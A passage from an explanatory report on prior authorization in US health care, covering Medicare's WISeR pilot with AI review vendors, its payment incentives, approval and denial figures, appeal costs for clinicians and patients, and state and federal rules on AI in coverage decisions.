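The company receives this only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits. It gets nothing if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, and it must return the money if an appeal later succeeds. The table's $100 cost to the company for an extra review is also invented.

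| Outcome for a patient who needs the device | Company's gain or loss after the first review |
|---|---|
| Company approves the request at once | $0 |
| Company refuses and the doctor gives up | +$1,900 |
| Company refuses, then approves a resubmission | −$100 |
| Company refuses, but the patient has the device implanted and wins an appeal | $0 or a small loss |

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules discourage wrong refusals because the company bears the cost of every resubmission. The strength of this deterrent depends on how often doctors resubmit. If doctors contested half of 100 wrong refusals and won each time, the company would still make $90,000 on the 100. It would lose money only if doctors got more than 95 percent of them reversed. The argument is stronger for cheap services. The company would earn $95 on a $400 injection, and would lose money once doctors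 got about half of its wrong refusals reversed.

Companies may be paid for some refusals that have little to do with whether the care was necessary. The guide allows a company to refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient information, and the conditions for payment don't appear to exclude such refusals. If a doctor's office forgot to attach a scan report and never resubmitted the request, the company could still earn its $1,900.

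The quality score is supposed to restrain the companies, but EFF points out that a poor score reduces their pay by only 5 to 10 percent. The reduction applies to all of a company's payments for the quarter. A company with 1,000 paid refusals at $1,900 each would lose $190,000 if its score fell from the highest band to the lowest, and it could make up the loss with about 111 more paid refusals. A company could also miss 15 percent of the available quality points without losing any pay.

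The agency says it will audit decisions, and it can impose heavier penalties by withholding all payment or removing a company from the trial. A company that expected the audits to catch its wrong denials would have good reason to avoid making them. The agency has not published how many decisions it audits or what it has found, so outsiders can't judge how seriously the companies take the threat.

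The pay also gives the company a stake in each peer-to-peer call, because it loses a payment if its clinician agrees with the treating doctor. The company has less at stake in any one case than a Medicare Advantage insurer, which saves the whole $8,000 by refusing the same device. But the insurer receives a fixed payment per member, so it doesn't depend on refusals for all of its income.

### Approvals in Texas and Washington

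In Texas, where Cohere Health runs the reviews, about 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission. The figure rose to 84 percent "after physician review" at the company, leaving about 16 percent refused. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes the approval figures to Washington Post Intelligence.

Judging how well clinician review worked in Texas requires knowing what happened to those 220 requests. The software may have approved 620 requests and held 380, and Cohere's clinicians may then have approved 220 of the 380 before anyone received a refusal. If so, the clinicians approved 58 percent of the held requests, which would be some of the best evidence so far that their review is more than a formality.

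Alternatively, all 380 doctors may have received a non-affirmation, and Cohere may have approved 220 of the requests only after the doctors resubmitted them or asked for a call. In that case, Cohere's clinicians would have confirmed 220 refusals that the company later reversed, although many of the original files may have lacked documents.

The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, although PYMNTS's wording fits the first better. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62 percent as approvals on the physician's first try. Cohere's chief medical officer also expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what to document, which suggests that incomplete requests were common.

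Both figures are lower than the 92 percent of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers approved in full or in part in 2024. The comparison is unfair to Cohere because those insurers review a much wider range of care, while the agency chose the WISeR services for their history of misuse.

In Washington State, Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that Virtix acknowledged early procedural problems but called them a natural part of a pilot. A low approval rate could mean that doctors had been ordering many unnecessary procedures, that their paperwork was incomplete, or that Virtix wrongly refused requests.

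Washington and Arizona share a Medicare claims contractor, as do Texas and Oklahoma, and these contractors set the local coverage rules. Different local rules therefore could not be the reason if Virtix refused far more injections in Washington than its counterpart did in Arizona. EFF has posted agency spreadsheets on request volumes and submission status that may allow a rough comparison, but a proper one would need approval rates for each service.

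### Missed deadlines and the agency's warnings

The table shows early results and problems in each state. The companies' assignments are from *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* (Financial Express). Most of the problems are taken from letters the agency sent between January and March, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Newsweek, November 2026).

| State | Company | Early result or problem |
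|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | In late February, the agency learned that no decision letters had gone out |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | On 6 February, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its online portal, due on 5 January, missed an extended deadline of 5 February |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | One patient drove 10 hours over two trips for an injection |
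| Texas | Cohere Health | The company says most approved requests get an answer the same day |
| Washington | Virtix Health | The agency cited blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial |

The internal reports that EFF obtained show that companies missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests. One request went unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software was incomplete and largely untested with doctors' offices. Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, so early approvals in Ohio may not reflect the quality of review.

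Doctors could be refused payment even after their requests were approved. Doctors must put the tracking number that Medicare's system issues for each request on the bill. PYMNTS reports that doctors in Arizona who had approval were refused payment because the number often arrived days later. One provider who commented on Innovaccer's service in Ohio reported waiting more than six weeks for a number. Clinician review can't prevent these failures because they don't come from misjudging the patient's need for care.

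Peer-to-peer calls were also slow. The agency says a resubmission that includes a call has the same deadline as any other, normally three days. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, doctors in Arizona spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a call and then waited weeks for it. RISE's *New report*, another summary of the Washington Post's findings, also mentions long waits. A call must end in a decision, but that rule does little for patients whose doctors can't get a call.

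In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals. Hanson reports that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. The sample is small, and hospitals have a financial interest in the issue because they lose income when procedures are delayed. Still, the agency's own letters make their account more credible.

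Accounts differ on which company had to submit a corrective action plan, a formal plan for fixing its failures. In September, EFF named Virtix. In the letters released in October, the agency demanded a plan from Innovaccer on 20 February and threatened to withhold its pay, while in the letter to Virtix that Hanson quotes, the agency raised complaints and asked about denials. Both accounts could be right if the agency also demanded a plan from Virtix. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* says at least four of the six companies received a request for information or for a plan.

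Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The letters don't contradict Zyter's account, and Hanson notes that they don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. They cover only the first three months, when a hurried launch would have caused trouble even for a company with excellent reviewers.

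### Fewer injections and implants

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first measurement of the trial's effect on care in a JAMA research letter in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises it. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the six trial states with the rest of the country before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026). If use of a service fell further in the trial states than elsewhere, they attributed the difference to the trial.

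| Service | Change per month relative to other states | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 encounters | −15.0% |
| Other WISeR services | −56.3 encounters | −19.5% |

If the monthly figures are averages per state, patients in the trial states had about 6,000 fewer of these encounters over the six months in the records studied. TechTarget reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that didn't require prior authorization. A general decline in visits is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, and the trial probably caused most of it.

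Some of those patients may still have been waiting for their injections. If every injection were delayed by four weeks, about 15 percent of those due in the first 26 weeks would fall after the end of June, which is as large as the drop the researchers measured. Delays weren't that long everywhere, so postponement probably explains only part of the drop. Monthly figures would help separate delayed care from lost care, because a steady delay would cause a sharp drop at the start followed by a recovery, whereas if care were lost, the number of injections would still be low in June.

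Refusals may not explain all of the remaining fall either. A doctor who expects weeks of paperwork may prescribe painkillers and never send a request, so there is no non-affirmation to review or correct. If Innovaccer approved everything at first, as it said it would, any early fall in Ohio must have come mainly from delay or discouragement.

Neprash said the researchers can't yet answer "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". A 15 percent reduction would be a success if the injections patients didn't get were useless, but a serious failure if they would have let people walk without pain. To find out, independent clinicians would have to read the files of patients who were denied care, as the inspector general's panel did for Medicare Advantage, and of similar patients whose doctors never requested authorization.

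### The agency's defence

The agency says it chose services that have published coverage rules, can usually wait, and have a record of fraud or waste. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, a 2026 paper on what the trial must demonstrate, calls that choice defensible. The agency also argues that unnecessary procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection, so refusing to cover those procedures can protect patients as well as save money.

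Skin substitutes are the best example of the spending the trial, called WISeR, targets. Medicare's average spending each time a patient received one rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures reported by Financial Express. Patients' needs are unlikely to explain a ninefold increase. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationwide in 2024 on services included in the trial.

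This is a strong argument for acting on skin substitutes, but it has little bearing on the other services, which accounted for only about $2 billion. About two-thirds of the encounters missing from Neprash and Barnett's data were epidural injections. The trial also includes skin substitutes only in states where the claims contractor has a local coverage rule for them. The government can also address the problem by changing what Medicare pays for skin substitutes, which KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* lists as a separate measure. Paying less for an overpriced product doesn't require judging whether an individual patient needs it.

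From July 2026, doctors who had submitted at least ten requests and had 90 percent of them approved could qualify for an exemption from review. This should let the companies focus on doctors whose requests often fail to meet the rules. Texas's state medical association has also published a fairly favourable article, West's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, though the article's praise for Cohere's portal comes from Cohere.

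The agency's claim that these services can wait may not hold for services added later. A June 2025 planning document released by EFF discusses adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, and says some reviews would have to be more urgent. Companies often missed the three-day deadline for back injections, and the same delays would be much more dangerous for a patient waiting to start chemotherapy.

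### Attempts in Congress to stop the trial

Members of both parties in the House of Representatives have opposed the trial. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment to block spending on it, but Congress left the amendment out of the funding law signed in February 2026, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. The Republican-led committee tried again in June 2026 with a bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare, as Olsen (2026) reports in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

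In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that the agency that runs Medicare should have submitted the document to Congress before the trial took effect. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then proposed a resolution to repeal the trial. On 16 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking it up (Hanson; Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

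The House funding bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

### Unpublished figures on calls and appeals

Democrats in Congress have also asked the agency for more data (Olsen, 2026). There appear to be no public figures on how many doctors asked for a peer-to-peer call, how long they waited or how often the call changed the decision. There also appear to be none on how many patients went ahead with care after a non-affirmation, how many of them appealed the denied claim, or how many won.

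To calculate what it owes a company, the agency has to know which refusals the company reversed on resubmission and which claims Medicare paid after an appeal, so it should already have some of the answers. Resubmissions for refusals issued between January and March were due by 28 July 2026, so the agency could publish the share of those refusals that doctors contested and the share that the companies reversed, broken down by company and service.

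Results on appeals will take longer, because a patient can appeal only after receiving the service and having the bill denied. Those results will leave out anyone who, like Mr Reed, couldn't risk having to pay.

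## What review and appeal cost clinicians and patients

Mr Reed's doctor may let the refusal stand, even though she thinks it is wrong, if contesting it costs more in staff time than her practice earns from the injection. Estimates of what these disputes cost come from surveys of doctors, a few clinics that calculated their own costs, and hospital groups that stand to benefit from high estimates.

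### Hours of work

In the AMA's December 2025 survey, physicians reported completing an average of 40 prior authorization requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request. Two in five said they employed staff who worked only on prior authorization. The averages a year earlier were 39 requests and 13 hours, so the workload had not fallen in the six months after the insurers' pledge, though most of the pledge's deadlines were still to come.

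These are doctors' own estimates, and the AMA's way of recruiting them probably pushes the averages up. For the 2024 edition, the AMA accepted only physicians who complete such requests in a typical week, excluding those who rarely deal with insurers. The time per request is easier to believe because *Practice characteristics and prior authorization costs*, an older study of nine primary care practices in central New York, also found about 20 minutes, although one request took nearly two hours.

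Disputed requests take longer. Bingham, Chennupati and Osmundson (2022), in *Estimating the Practice-Level and National Cost Burden of Treatment-Related Prior Authorization*, listed the steps of prior authorization in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's radiation oncology department and priced each employee's time. A request took between 51 and 95 minutes, and one that needed a peer-to-peer call took at least 92. According to the American Society for Radiation Oncology's *Prior authorization costs radiation oncology clinics more than $40 million each year* (2021), the average staff cost was $27.51 if the insurer approved the request at once and $100.55 if it required a call. The researchers relied on the department's internal estimates of working hours, so the figures are more detailed than a survey answer, but they are not measured times.

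Bingham said that arranging a call took longer than holding it. In the cancer-imaging study described earlier, the call itself averaged 33.5 minutes. Robeznieks reports in *Facing care denial, oncologist sees 4-week wait for P2P consult* that Debra Patt, the Texas oncologist, waited four weeks for a call that brought approval after a brief discussion.

Doctors may also need to appeal after a call. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* reports that doctors at the cancer centre held calls over 169 of 206 denials. The call alone secured approval in 67 cases, and another 38 were approved only after a further appeal.

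Vanderbilt's department spent an estimated $491,989 a year on this work, and 94 percent of that went to treatments that insurers approved. Insurers could reply that doctors order fewer unnecessary treatments when they know someone will check, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a study of submitted requests.

### A denial team at one clinic

*Insurers overturn 80% of denied IBD therapy claims on appeal*, from Becker's ASC, summarises an account by three clinicians at a Penn Medicine clinic in Philadelphia that treats inflammatory bowel disease (IBD). The clinic had about 29 denials a month that needed an appeal in early 2021, and between 35 and 50 by late 2022. In the most common dispute, a doctor raised the dose of a drug that was losing its effect, and the insurer refused to cover the higher dose because it was off-label.

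At first, a gastroenterologist, a pharmacist and an advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) fitted the appeals around their other work. In spring 2021, the clinic began assigning the tasks to particular staff. The pharmacy team completed the forms, filed the appeals, followed up with insurers and coordinated with the patient and the pharmacy or infusion centre. Advanced practice providers took the peer-to-peer calls and wrote the letters, using a set of templates that grew to more than 15. After a second site hired a full-time IBD pharmacist in 2023, the pharmacy team took over the letters too.

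The templates cut the time needed to write a letter from 45–60 minutes to 20–30 minutes. But pharmacy technicians spent another 20–90 minutes per denial on follow-up calls, which a better letter doesn't shorten. If every denial needs one letter, 50 denials a month take up to 25 hours of writing with the templates and up to 75 hours on the phone.

The clinicians believe the templates also made their appeals more effective, though Becker's ASC gives no success rates. Staff at both sites rated the new arrangement highly, but those at the second site said they still needed more help as denials kept rising. A practice with three denials a month could copy the templates but could hardly hire a pharmacist to use them. In a 2024 ASTRO survey, three in five radiation oncologists said that prior authorization had forced them to hire more staff.

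### The billion-dollar estimates

Premier, a company that negotiates purchases for hospitals, estimated that providers spent $25.7 billion in 2023 contesting denied claims. It surveyed 280 member hospitals, which reported that insurers denied about 15 percent of their claims, and applied that rate to the 3 billion claims that insurers process each year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Providers 'potentially wasted' almost $18B in 2023 overturning claims denials, Premier estimates*. Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion* gives the cost of contesting a claim as $57.23:

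3 billion × 0.15 × $57.23 ≈ $25.7 billion

This calculation treats every denied claim as contested and depends on a village doctor's claims resembling a hospital's. Both assumptions are doubtful, since providers write off many small denials. Premier also describes the total as 23 percent higher than the previous year's $19.7 billion, but the increase is 30 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from one survey answer, the cost per claim, which was $43.84 the year before.

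The American Hospital Association (AHA) says in *5 Things to Know about the Costs of Caring Report 2026* (2026) that hospitals spent $43 billion in 2025 trying to collect payments that insurers owed them. That figure covers collection in general, so it isn't the cost of appeals and can't be added to Premier's total. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AHA*, the association also put spending on overturning denials at almost $18 billion in 2025, citing Premier, which had published the same amount for 2023.

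Hospitals clearly spend a lot on these disputes, but both organisations represent or serve hospitals, and their totals mostly concern bills for care already given. The totals don't show what it costs to contest a refusal like Mrs Hall's, or how much of the spending is due to automated denials.

### What patients report

The best recent evidence from patients is *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a June 2026 report from the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health policy research. It covers 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, interviewed between July and October 2025. Twenty-one percent said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. Thirteen percent reported a prior authorization denial and 8 percent a claim denial, meaning a refusal to pay after treatment.

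| What people reported | Prior authorization denial | Claim denial |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed care | 41% | 30% |
| A health problem got worse | 28% | About 20% |
| The household spent more money | About 30% | Nearly 70% |
| Medical debt they were still paying off | Not reported | 43% |
| Result, among those who appealed | 30% got the recommended care, 25% an alternative | 33% had the bill reduced or cancelled |
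| Insurer upheld the denial, among those who appealed | About 33% | 36% |

The Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026), the accompanying press release, says the sample represents about 130.6 million adults. On that basis, nearly 5 million would say that a health problem in their household got worse because of a prior authorization denial. The true number could be quite different, because two adults in one household may have described the same denial, and patients can't know how they would have fared with a prompt approval. Response rates were also low, between 1.5 and 14.4 percent depending on how the researchers reached people. People angry at an insurer may be more willing to answer, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

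Appeals often lasted longer than the need for care. Nearly 80 percent of survey respondents who had received a decision on a prior authorization appeal had waited at least two weeks for it. In two weeks, Mrs Hall would have missed most of her three-week stay, although the survey excludes people her age.

The foundation also held focus groups, in which some participants said providers had threatened to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors while an appeal was pending. Sally, in her forties, called before a breast ultrasound and was told her insurance would cover it. The insurer then refused to pay, and she described being passed between people who took days to return her messages. Mary, in her twenties, stopped seeking treatment for a continuing problem because she expected another denial.

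### Whether delay causes the harm

In the AMA's latest survey, 26 percent of doctors said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, and 8 percent said it had led to disability, permanent bodily damage or death, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026). A doctor who completes 40 requests a week handles about 2,000 a year, and remembering one case of harm is enough to be included in these percentages. The survey therefore suggests that serious harm happens, but it can't show how often.

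Clinical records give firmer figures on delay. Among the 206 radiotherapy denials, treatment started late in 72 cases, by a median of five days and in one case by 49. Even when the insurer eventually approved the original plan unchanged, treatment started late in 43 of 127 cases. In 21 cases the insurer required a lower dose. The median biologically effective dose, which accounts for how doctors divide the radiation into sessions, fell from a planned 60 gray to 37.5.

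The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether those patients did worse. The researchers cite a review of 46 studies that linked delayed radiotherapy after surgery to more recurrences of breast and head and neck cancer. But most of their own patients had cancer that had already spread, for whom a five-day wait may matter less. Not every change was necessarily harmful, either. In 51 of the 64 cases with widespread disease, the doctor had requested treatment outside national guidelines, so some insurers may have been right to object.

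Studies of inflammatory bowel disease (IBD) come closer to measuring outcomes. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* (Chen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which prior authorization delayed IBD drugs by 7 days, or 29 if an appeal was needed, and longer delays were associated with worse outcomes. Becker's ASC cites a similar study in which delays were associated with a 13 percent increase in the use of IBD-related care, including emergency visits and surgery.

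These correlations are plausible signs of harm, since untreated inflammation can get worse within weeks. They don't prove harm, because sicker patients are also more likely to face a dispute. At the Penn clinic, insurers most often refused higher doses, which doctors order for patients whose drug is failing. Many of those patients might have been hospitalized even with immediate approval. Comparing similar patients before and after an insurer stopped requiring approval for a drug would provide stronger evidence.

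### Who gives up

About half of the people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who had a denial said they appealed it, while KFF found that under 1 percent of denied marketplace claims were appealed. The rates differ partly because KFF counted every denied claim, including billing errors that a patient may never notice, while the survey asked about refusals of recommended care that people remembered. Some respondents may also have counted it as an appeal when they complained by phone or their doctor sent the claim again.

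Among people who didn't appeal a prior authorization denial, 43 percent doubted it would make a difference, 34 percent weren't sure they had the right, and 32 percent didn't know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). In the AMA's latest survey of doctors, 59 percent cited past failures as a reason for not appealing, down from 67 percent a year earlier. Lack of staff time was a reason for 52 percent, and 49 percent said the patient couldn't wait.

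Pessimism about appeals seems excessive in Medicare Advantage, where insurers reverse most appealed denials. It is more reasonable in private insurance, where only 30 percent of people who appealed a prior authorization denial got the care their doctor had recommended.

The available figures don't clearly show that poorer patients appeal less. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reports an earlier Commonwealth Fund survey of working-age adults on whether they had challenged a bill for care they thought their insurance covered. Forty-six percent of those with incomes below twice the federal poverty level had done so, compared with 48 percent of those above four times that level. Rates for Black, Hispanic and white adults also differed little, ranging from 44 to 49 percent.

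The reasons for not challenging a bill differed more by income. Among those who let the bill stand, 58 percent of the poorer group weren't sure they had the right to challenge it, compared with 45 percent of the richer group. Richer people more often said that they lacked time or that the amount was too small. A clearer letter might help people who are unsure of their rights, but it wouldn't do much for those who have decided that a small bill isn't worth their time. But these results concern unexpected bills, and people may behave differently when an insurer refuses treatment in advance.

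The effects of language and illness are harder to assess. The foundation interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its 2025 survey doesn't cover patients who speak neither, and people too ill to appeal may also have been too ill to answer it. In the radiotherapy study, age, sex and race made no significant difference to delays or reversals, but the study included only 19 Black patients, too few to rule out a moderate difference by race. The cancer centre's staff also handled the disputes, which may have protected patients who couldn't have managed one alone.

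### When an appeal isn't worth the staff time

A former chief medical officer who co-founded Authsnap, a company with a commercial interest in the problem, writes in HIT Consultant that staff gave up on $400 claims because an appeal took three hours. Whether that makes financial sense depends on the chance of winning. If *p* is that chance, *V* is what the practice gains by winning and *C* is the cost of the appeal, then contesting the denial pays when

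*p* × *V* > *C*

Suppose staff time costs $40 an hour, so a three-hour appeal costs $120. The table shows the smallest gain that would justify the appeal, and what would happen if the cost fell by half.

| Chance of winning | Appeal costs $120 | Appeal costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $480 | $240 |
| 50% | $240 | $120 |
| 80% | $150 | $75 |

The practice should contest the $400 claim if it has an even chance of winning. Giving up would make sense only if it expected to lose about three times in four, paid its staff much more, or had more valuable work for them. Doctors who underestimate their chances can therefore lose money. A practice that thinks its chance is 25 percent when it is actually 80 percent passes up an average gain of $200 on each such claim.

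Mr Reed's case is worse because he hasn't had the injection yet. If it costs $400 and the practice would keep $100 after expenses, contesting the refusal is worth only $80 to the practice, even with an 80 percent chance of winning. Relief from pain might be worth thousands of dollars to him, but that doesn't appear in the practice's accounts. Many doctors contest such refusals at a loss because they care about the patient. A practice that relies on their goodwill will still tend to contest refusals of expensive drugs and accept refusals of cheap, necessary care.

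The case manager at Mrs Hall's hospital would do the work of the appeal, but the nursing facility would receive the payment for her stay there. The hospital has a reason to help because it wants her bed for another patient, but it could also free the bed by sending her home.

Insurers also weigh the cost of handling a claim against its value. Signing denials in batches made it cheap for Cigna to reject small claims, but medical practices still had to pay someone to write each appeal letter.

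### Letters written by software

Software that drafts appeals could reduce the work of appealing. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, encourages patients to use AI against insurers that use it to deny care. Stories of patients who won with AI's help, like Amy Smith's, don't show how many would have won without it.

The closest measured results come from simpler tools. Penn's templates, which use no AI, roughly halved the time spent writing. Chen and colleagues tested software at Northwell Health in New York that is meant to prevent denials. It compares a radiotherapy request with the insurer's published rules and shows staff what is missing before they send it. Insurers initially denied 2.6 percent of 2,403 requests made with the software, compared with 7.6 percent of 4,148 made without it, and the median time to approval fell from 4.2 to 2.8 working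 days.

Doctors at those clinics prescribed much the same treatments as before, which suggests that many of the earlier denials came from incomplete requests. But the researchers did not assign clinics to the software at random, most of the comparison cases were older, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. The software follows fixed rules, so its results can't be credited to AI.

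A language model might write an appeal letter faster than someone using a template, but someone would still have to wait on hold and check the letter. If the model drafted Mrs Hall's appeal from the same 60 pages, it could repeat the claim that she walks 150 feet. Whoever checked the letter could easily miss the error, as did the doctors who sent erroneous AI drafts to patients unedited.

Making appeal letters easier to write would also increase their number. An appeals physician who decides 20 cases in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If her caseload doubles because the insurer hires nobody to share the extra appeals, she has 12 minutes for each, and the letters may be longer. Some of the extra appeals would be for care that doesn't meet the coverage rules, and reviewing them would take time away from patients with strong cases.

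More appeals could still help by making wrong denials unprofitable. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 tests that cost $400 each, spends $300 handling each appeal, and always reverses the denial. Compared with approving all the tests, it saves $33,000 if patients appeal 10 denials but loses $2,000 if they appeal 60. But the insurer can automate too. If software cut the cost of handling an appeal to $10, the insurer would save $15,400 even with 60 appeals.

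## Rules and designs meant to make clinician review work

An appeal corrects a wrong denial only after the patient has lost time, so most of the recent laws are meant to improve the original decision. They require a qualified person to make or confirm any denial on medical grounds. Their other requirements for that person vary, and none of the laws compared below sets a minimum time for the review.

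### Medicare Advantage rules

Before Mrs Hall's plan can refuse her stay as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision. According to FindLaw, the reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence, which can be from any state. The Medicare agency also proposed, in wording reproduced by Intellicure, that the reviewer have expertise "appropriate" to the service. Ziegler reports that the final rule, issued in April 2023, adopted the standard of expertise that already applied to appeals. "Appropriate" doesn't clearly mean the treating doctor's specialty, so a plan could argue that a general internist is qualified to judge a rehabilitation stay.

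The plan must also consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendation and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency said that software can assist with a decision, but that a decision based on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances breaks the rule. Software also can't apply coverage criteria that the plan hasn't published. A plan that ended Mrs Hall's stay on day 16 only because similar patients left then would break the rule. It would be much harder to catch a medical director who saw the prediction, glanced at the notes and agreed with the software.

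The agency enforces these rules through audits, warning letters, corrective plans and fines. Ziegler doubts this is enough, because the health department reported in 2018 that the agency's audits found the same types of violation every year. In December 2024 the agency proposed further safeguards on AI, but it dropped them from the final rule in April 2025, after the change of administration.

### State laws

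In April 2026, KFF counted nine states with laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) later put the number at more than a dozen, partly because it includes an Illinois law on billing codes. The table compares the Medicare Advantage rules with three state laws now in force. Its sources for the state laws are the text of the California statute in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), the National Law Review's account of Washington's law, and the Arizona Legislature's (2025) summary of Arizona's law.

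| Rules | Who can deny care | Limits on software | What the reviewer must consider | Disclosure and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Licensed professional with appropriate expertise | Can assist, but the decision must rest on the individual patient | Medical history, doctor's recommendation, clinical notes | Audits, warning letters, fines |
| California | Licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Can't deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Doctor's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | State can inspect the software and fine the plan for each failure |
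| Washington (June 2026) | Licensed professional acting within their scope of practice | Can't be the only basis for a denial | The same as in California | Patient and doctor learn the reviewer's credentials; insurer reports the share of denials aided by AI |
| Arizona (July 2026) | Insurer's medical director | No mention of software | Each case individually, with no list of records | No new reporting duty or penalty |

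Some other states have stricter specialty rules for reviewers. In Iowa, reviewers must meet state specialty and experience requirements, and the requesting doctor must receive a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications. From January 2027, Georgia will require a clinical peer to take part before an AI system can issue a denial.

Arizona requires the medical director to use "independent medical judgment", and Utah will require the same from January 2027. In both states, this means the director can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation. The requirement doesn't make the director independent of the insurer, which still pays her.

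The word "solely" weakens several of these laws. If Mrs Hall's medical director reads the software's summary, opens one page of the chart and signs, the insurer could claim to have complied because the director used two sources. California's law avoids this problem by banning software denials outright and requiring the reviewer to consider the clinical history. A computer log showing that the reviewer never opened the history would give the state good evidence of a breach.

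California's ban on software that delays care could even cover a program that approves some requests at once and holds the rest for a clinician, since it arguably delays the ones it holds. The law's AI provisions don't define "delay", and insurers would probably argue that a request decided within the legal deadline, normally five business days, isn't delayed.

Indiana has a stricter rule on reviewing records, but it concerns billing. An insurer there can't use an automated system to lower a billing code on medical grounds unless a person reviews the patient's medical record, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). Most prior authorization laws are less explicit about whether a reviewer must read the record.

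State laws wouldn't help Mrs Hall, because Medicare Advantage follows federal rules. They also generally don't apply to self-funded employer plans, which cover most workers with job-based insurance. Federal law entitles those workers to a "full and fair" review, but KFF notes that regulators haven't yet explained what this means when software is involved.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

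In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. He also told the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by 11 March 2026. Commerce had published no evaluation by about July, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

The Justice Department had supported one lawsuit, in which the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's general law on discrimination by algorithms. A federal court suspended enforcement of that law in April, and Colorado replaced it with a much narrower one in May. The lawsuit did not concern Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect in January 2027.

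An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a broad override would need an act of Congress. In 2025, Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The White House has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while letting states enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models. A rule about who can sign a denial would probably survive that bill because it doesn't regulate model development, but it is less clear whether it would survive the White House proposal.

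The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the executive order could still push states towards weaker rules that insurers can evade more easily. Arizona's experience suggests that weaker wording can also have an advantage. An early version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned the use of AI in any denial that involves medical judgment. The final law requires independent judgment and does not mention AI. It allows software a larger role than the early version did, but opponents would find it hard to attack as an AI law. It also bars a medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from a nurse or vendor.

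### The case against relying on a human reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, such as recognising when a recommendation is wrong. The policies may do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a poor algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

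Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green wrote about governments, but his argument fits health insurers fairly well. The experiments on doctors support his claim that people often defer to wrong advice. Ziegler adds that UnitedHealthcare, Cigna and Humana claim people already review their denials, so Medicare's requirement may have changed little at those companies. She found no evidence that the requirement has made decisions more accurate.

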